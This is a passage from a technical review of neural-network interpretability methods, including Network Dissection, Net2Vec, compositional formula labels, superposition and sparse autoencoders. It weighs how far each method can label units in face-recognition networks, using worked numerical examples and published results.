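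The comparison with VGG is less decisive than the one with the smaller classifier. To compare models of similar size, the investigators reduced each to at most 50 variables, either by principal component analysis or by keeping a subset of the units. Principal components mix the units, so they would hide any unit that followed one attribute, and a subset of 50 could easily leave out the best ones. The smaller classifier, which has the β-VAE's encoder, is a fairer test of what the training objective contributes. Its poorer match to the neurons is evidence that learning to classify does not separate properties as the neurons do. Its units could still follow attributes that none of the 159 neurons followed.

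## Whether one label per unit fails in object and scene networks too

When a one-word label fits a unit in a face network badly, the cause could be either faces or the method. Comparison with the object and scene networks for which Bau and colleagues designed Network Dissection helps to separate these causes, because a shortcoming that also appears there can't come from faces alone. Researchers have measured how much better a concept fits a combination of units than a single unit, and how much a longer description adds to a unit's label. More recent work replaces the units with a larger set of learned directions.

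### Combinations of filters

Fong and Vedaldi (2018), in *Net2Vec*, let each concept draw on all the filters of a layer. They kept Broden and the rule that each filter counts as active at one position in two hundred. For each concept they learned a weight $w_k$ for every filter *k*, and marked a position as part of the concept if the weights of the filters active there added up to more than zero:

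$$\sum_k w_k \,\mathbb{1}\big[A_k(x) > T_k\big] > 0$$

Network Dissection is the special case in which one weight is 1 and the others are 0. Fong and Vedaldi tested an AlexNet trained on ImageNet, using the 682 Broden concepts with outlines. For each concept, they used training pictures to pick the best single filter and fit the weights, then compared that filter with the weighted combination on separate pictures. In a second task, they used the average of each activation map to judge whether a concept appeared anywhere in the picture. The table gives the share of concepts for which the combination did at least as well as the best single filter.

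| Task | conv1 | conv2 | conv3 | conv4 | conv5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlining the concept | 91.6% | 86.8% | 84.0% | 82.3% | 75.7% |
| Judging whether it is present | 87.8% | 90.2% | 85.0% | 87.9% | 88.1% |

Combinations of filters often performed two to four times as well as single filters in several networks trained with labels, and five to six times as well in networks trained without labels.

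A concept rarely needs the whole layer, though. When Fong and Vedaldi kept only the conv5 filters with the largest weights and refitted the weights, outlining a concept worked best with 8 of the 256 filters for parts and materials, 16 for objects and 128 for colours. Judging whether a concept was present stopped improving at about 50 filters for most kinds of concept and at about 15 for scenes.

Some of the gain in outlining probably comes from the size of the masks rather than from how the network encodes concepts. One filter's mask covers 0.5% of all positions, while sixteen together can cover up to 8%, so a combination can match large concepts that a single filter's mask is too small to match. This would explain why colours need so many filters and parts so few, but not why materials need only eight. The second task uses no masks, so this limit doesn't apply, and its results are better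 evidence that single filters leave information out.

The outlining scores also count only pictures that contain the concept. A combination for "dog" is therefore not penalised for firing on cats in other pictures, and the learned weights for "dog" and "cat" were very similar (a cosine similarity of 0.81). The result shows that outlining a dog usually takes several filters, but it is weaker evidence of how many are needed to tell a dog from a cat. This way of scoring would fail badly with faces, because every picture labelled "lipstick" contains a mouth in the usual place, and a combination could score well by outlining mouths. An investigator would have to include mouths without lipstick in both the fitting and the scoring.

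Filters also respond to several concepts at once. Filter 66 in conv5, for example, responds to the torsos of sheep, horses and cows. Some sharing is unavoidable when 682 concepts are each matched to the best of 256 filters, an average of 2.7 concepts per filter. But the matches were spread unevenly, and a substantial share of the conv5 filters were not the best match for any concept.

### Formulas instead of single words

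The alternative is to keep the single unit and improve its description. Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, labelled units with logical formulas that join concepts with AND, OR and NOT. Their search starts from the concepts with the highest IoU. It joins each one to every other concept in each possible way and keeps the ten best formulas, then repeats this until the formulas reach a set length.

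A logical formula can describe a unit more accurately than a single concept. Unit 483 of the scene classifier, a ResNet-18, is labeled "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". Suppose a similar unit fires on 1,000 pixels, and water covers 4,000 pixels, of which 2,500 are blue. The unit fires on 100 of the blue water pixels and 600 of the other water pixels. Its IoU with "water" is 700/4,300, or 0.16. Its IoU with "water AND NOT blue" is 600/1,900, or 0.32, because the formula excludes the blue water, where the unit rarely fires.

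Unit 106 responds to sports grounds in general, but Network Dissection labels it "bullring", the best single-word match, with an IoU of 0.05. A three-concept formula raises the IoU to 0.12, and a ten-concept formula raises it to 0.17. The longest formula includes pitches, volleyball courts, baseball fields, tennis courts and other sports grounds, but excludes football fields.

The average IoU across the layer's 512 units rose from 0.059 with single concepts to 0.099 with formulas of up to ten, and hardly rose beyond that. An increase was inevitable, because the search can always keep a shorter formula, and with 1,105 concepts some longer formulas will fit better by chance. Running the same search on random mixtures of units would show how much of the gain is specific to units. Mu and Andreas suggest that the average remains low because of noise, mistakes by the units and concepts missing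 from Broden, and the fixed mask size must contribute too.

They then inspected 128 units by hand to see whether each formula described one thing or several:

| What the unit responds to | Units | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One visual property, described by related words | 50 | towers |
| One visual property, described by unrelated words | 28 | "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape", for vertical rails |
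| A narrower version of a Broden concept | 10 | water that isn't blue |
| At least some unrelated concepts | 40 | – |

The last row contains the polysemantic units, 31% of the sample. No single word would be right for them, however large the dictionary. One description could in principle be enough for the other 69%, but the dictionary's best word is often too narrow, too broad or irrelevant. These figures depend on the inspectors' judgements of what counts as one property, but they suggest that when a unit in a scene network matches several concepts, it is usually because the dictionary has several names for parts of one thing. The same explanation seemed likely for the two cheek labels of Unit 142 in the gender network.

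A formula search could test that explanation on a face network by comparing "rosy cheeks OR 5 o'clock shadow" with "left cheek OR right cheek". It would need pictures labelled for all four concepts. Formulas with NOT would also need reliable labels showing which concepts are absent, which the Face Dictionary's mixed collections may not provide. *CoSy* (2024) notes that the method, like Network Dissection, requires images with the concepts outlined and applies mainly to convolutional units.

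Later versions address weaknesses of the search. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) fits formulas to chosen ranges of a unit's activation instead of only the top 0.5%, which would help with units whose moderate responses carry information. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) aims to guarantee the best formula, since a search that keeps only ten candidates at each step can miss it.

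### More features than units

A common explanation for polysemantic units is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has units by giving each feature its own direction and letting the directions overlap. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) defines the features as an "overcomplete set of directions", meaning there are more directions than dimensions.

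Two units are enough to see how this works. Suppose a layer has to represent wrinkles, grey hair and beards. It could use the first unit for wrinkles, the second for grey hair, and both together, at 0.71 each, for beards. A later layer can look for beards by adding 0.71 times each unit's activation:

| What the picture shows | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Sum for "beard" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrinkles | 1 | 0 | 0.71 |
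| Grey hair | 0 | 1 | 0.71 |
| Beard | 0.71 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Wrinkles and grey hair | 1 | 1 | 1.41 |

With a threshold of 0.9, the sum detects beards correctly if each face has only one of the three features. No unit stands for "beard", and both units are polysemantic. Labelling the first unit "wrinkles" would be partly right.

The arrangement fails in the last row, where a wrinkled, grey-haired woman gets a higher sum for "beard" than a bearded man does. Sharing units causes few errors unless the features often occur together, as wrinkles and grey hair do.

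In a scene classifier, the features that compete for one position of an activation map are usually mutually exclusive. A patch that shows a dog rarely also shows an airplane, so the two can share units safely. But a patch of cheek always has a colour, a texture and a shape, and may also have stubble and a smile line. A face network may therefore benefit less from superposition, and may do better to represent traits that occur together with separate directions or a single joint direction. This is inferred from the example rather than measured.

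Polysemantic units are also harder to recognise in face networks. The GoogLeNet unit that responds to jets and white ellipsoids seems polysemantic, though shape might connect the two. A face unit that responds to wrinkles and grey hair could be polysemantic, or it could represent the single concept of old age.

Superposition can produce polysemantic units, but so can rotating a layer that has a unit for every feature, as with the dog and lamp units. Rotation alone may explain the polysemantic units in the embedding of a recognition network.

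### Sparse autoencoders

If features are overlapping directions, the remedy is to find the directions. A sparse autoencoder takes a layer's activations $\mathbf{x}$, encodes them as a longer list of feature values that are mostly zero, and rebuilds $\mathbf{x}$ from these. In a common version, training minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\big\|\mathbf{x} - f_{\text{dec}}(f_{\text{enc}}(\mathbf{x}))\big\|_2^2 + \lambda\,\big\|f_{\text{enc}}(\mathbf{x})\big\|_1\Big]$$

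where the first term penalises errors in the rebuilt activations and the second penalises the total size of the feature values. Other versions simply keep the *k* largest values and set the rest to zero.

With sparse autoencoders, the goal is still one label per unit, but the units are the autoencoder's features instead of the network's filters. *Position* (2025), a primer and argument about sparse autoencoders, calls a feature interpretable if its values correspond to the presence or absence of a single concept, which is what Network Dissection was meant to find in filters.

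Correlated attributes can cause errors in the autoencoder too. In the two-unit example, it could correctly describe the wrinkled, grey-haired face with two features of size 1, at a penalty of 2λ. The beard feature alone, at size 1.41, would match the same activations perfectly at a penalty of 1.41λ. Because this penalty is lower, training pushes the autoencoder toward the wrong description. If wrinkles and grey hair nearly always appeared together, an autoencoder might never learn separate features for them.

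Researchers who study general vision models have come to treat an autoencoder's features as hypotheses. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), which studies vision transformers, proposes testing each feature by changing it and observing how the model behaves. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) likewise notes that images that strongly activate a feature are not enough to establish its meaning.

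The features a sparse autoencoder finds also depend on the training run. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) argue on theoretical grounds in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* that two runs of an ordinary sparse autoencoder are likely to give different dictionaries of features, so a feature found in one run may have no counterpart in the other. Their modified design is more stable.

Work on face recognition has so far applied these autoencoders mainly to embeddings. Rot and colleagues tried several designs on AdaFace, a convolutional recogniser, and SwinFace, a transformer. Todorov and colleagues, whose search for a "bald" feature used a much smaller autoencoder, compare the two approaches by how closely the rebuilt embedding matches the original:

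| Autoencoder | Recogniser | Features | Active per picture | Cosine similarity to the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Todorov and colleagues | AdaFace | 8,192 | 32 | 0.774 |
| Todorov and colleagues | Swin transformer | 8,192 | 32 | 0.828 |
| Rot and colleagues | AdaFace | 65,536 | 400 | 0.9998 |
| Rot and colleagues | Swin transformer | 65,536 | 200 | 1.0000 |

With 32 active features, the autoencoder's reconstruction is missing between 31% and 40% of the embedding's squared length. In the embedding that Parde and colleagues studied, viewpoint lay in directions that vary little. An autoencoder trained to minimise total error would tend to lose such directions first, so a short list of features may omit viewpoint even if the embedding contains it. With 400 active features, almost nothing is missing, but describing a 512-number vector then takes 400 numbers, which is too many for anyone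 to read as a description of a face, even if every feature had a good label.

Todorov and colleagues accept the loss because they want directions for editing, and the features work well for that. They strengthened a feature until the decoded images showed the attribute as clearly as possible, then measured how similar the edited embedding remained to the original. The gain is the rise in CLIP's confidence that the attribute is present, which can't exceed 1.

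| Attribute | Largest gain | Similarity to the original |
|---|---|---|
| Bald | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Eyeglasses | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| Smiling | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| East Asian | 0.53 | 0.76 |

StyleCLIP, an earlier method that edits the picture and encodes it again, reached a gain of 0.96 for baldness but a similarity of only 0.49. A single direction in the recogniser's embedding was enough to change smiles, although they are of little use for recognising people. Ancestry is harder to change without also changing the person, probably because it is closely tied to the traits that identify someone.

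Todorov and colleagues do not run their search for "bald" on the embedding's own 512 elements, so their results show that useful directions exist, but not how much better they are than the best single element. This comparison would be easy to add, with each element's threshold set so that it is active as often as the features are.

### How far the scores can be trusted

Whether one kind of unit appears easier to interpret than another depends on the score used. IoU passed both of Oikarinen and colleagues' sanity checks, but several scores used in the evidence on faces and scenes did not.

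The most common human test is among the tests that fail to detect overly broad labels. Raters look at a unit's strongest responses and say whether a label fits, which measures how much of the unit's firing falls on the concept. Doubling the number of pictures with a given label by adding random ones did not lower this score for any unit tested. The ratings that Bau and colleagues collected for AlexNet can therefore show that a label is wrong, but not that it is too general. Todorov and colleagues use the same measure, with CLIP in place of human raters, when they require 80% of a feature's top pictures to match the concept.

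They rank features by the difference in activity rates, which has the opposite weakness of hardly changing when a label is too narrow. This difference is a rescaled version of balanced accuracy, the measure that Sun and colleagues used for DeepID2+. Suppose a unit fires on exactly the 100 pictures with eyeglasses in a set of 10,000, and someone labels only 50 of them. IoU falls from 1 to 0.5, but balanced accuracy falls only to 0.997, because the 50 unlabelled pictures with eyeglasses are a small share of the 9,950 pictures without the label.

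Using the two scores together gives some protection, since each is sensitive to the error the other misses. But Todorov and colleagues set a minimum only for the match among top pictures, so a feature that responds to bald men could pass as a feature for "man" if it ranked among the ten best for that word.

Oikarinen and colleagues attribute most of the failures to units that are rarely active. For units active on more than a tenth of the inputs, every score except the raters' passed the check for overly broad labels. Apparent gender splits a collection of faces roughly in half, so several of the scores are fairly safe to use for it. They are less safe for baldness, which is rarer. The hardest case is an autoencoder's features, which are active on 0.4% of pictures on average.

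They also tested the scores on units whose meaning is known, such as a classifier's output units, by checking whether correct labels scored above incorrect ones. On a scale where 1 is perfect and random guessing gives about 0, correlation between activation and concept did best at 0.88, followed by IoU at 0.81 and the raters' measure at 0.67. They think correlation does better because it uses the strength of each response instead of a fixed threshold.

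Correlation also needs no outlines, so it could score a unit for apparent age or gender. The effect size that Parde and colleagues reported for gender is the square of this correlation. The correlation with gender was about 0.20 for the best unit in their layer and about 0.07 for a typical unit. Their finding that no single unit follows gender therefore comes from a measure that passes the checks.

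### The case for single units

Defenders of Network Dissection can reply that single units come with the network, require no extra training, and match concepts far more often than random directions do. Avoiding the extra training now saves little computing time. Todorov and colleagues trained each autoencoder in about twenty minutes on one consumer graphics card, although this took some 17 million face embeddings. The greater advantage of single units is that they require fewer choices. An autoencoder's results depend on the number of features, the number allowed to be active, and the random starting weights, whereas anyone who examines Unit 142 of a given gender network examines the same unit.

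*Net2Vec* also contains some evidence in favour of labelling single units. For 82% of concepts in conv5, a filter's own IoU was significantly correlated with its weight in the fitted combination (counting negative weights as zero). A search through single units thus tends to find the main contributors, even if it misses how they work together. For 24% of concepts, the best single filter outlined the concept better than the combination did. Fong and Vedaldi attribute this to small training sets, mostly of 10 to 100 pictures, and to objects that fill less than 1% of the picture. A facial dictionary with few examples of a small feature, such as a mole, would have the same problem.

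A fitted combination can also find information the network has no reason to use, such as the difference between colour and greyscale pictures in the object classifier of Wang and colleagues. Chormai, Herrmann and colleagues (*Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces*, 2022) avoid this by choosing combinations by their effect on the prediction. They rotate a layer's activations and then rotate them back, which leaves the output unchanged. They look for the rotation that divides the layer into groups of directions with high relevance to the prediction. For the class "basketball" in VGG-16, four such groups corresponded to the court, the players' clothes, their faces and the ball. The search uses no concept labels, so people have to name the groups afterwards.

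The strongest part of the defence is that units are more interpretable than random directions. That finding comes from the convolutional layers of object and scene classifiers, and does not seem to extend to the embedding that Parde and colleagues measured.

### Which failures are particular to faces

A single word would describe many units in a face network badly even if faces posed no special problem. Scene and object classifiers already spread a concept over several filters and use one filter for several concepts. About a third of the units that Mu and Andreas inspected responded to unrelated things. Concept dictionaries also lack words for some things, such as vertical rails in scenes and kinds of nose in faces.

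The problem with embeddings comes from the training objective, so it should affect any network that compares pictures only by distance, whether they show faces, bodies or shoes. A researcher could check this by training one architecture on objects twice, once to classify them and once to produce embeddings, and dissecting both networks. If the embedding network had far fewer detectors in the same layer, the cause would be the objective rather than the use of faces.

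Overlapping concepts, concepts without a region and uniform crops are problems particular to faces, at least in degree. They come from the pictures and the labels, so they remain when directions replace units. In *Controllable Inversion of Black-Box Face Recognition Models via Diffusion* (2023), moving faces along a direction for age also added glasses, because age and glasses were correlated in the photographs used to train the image generator. Separating the two requires pictures of old people without glasses and young people with them, whether one uses a direction or a single unit.
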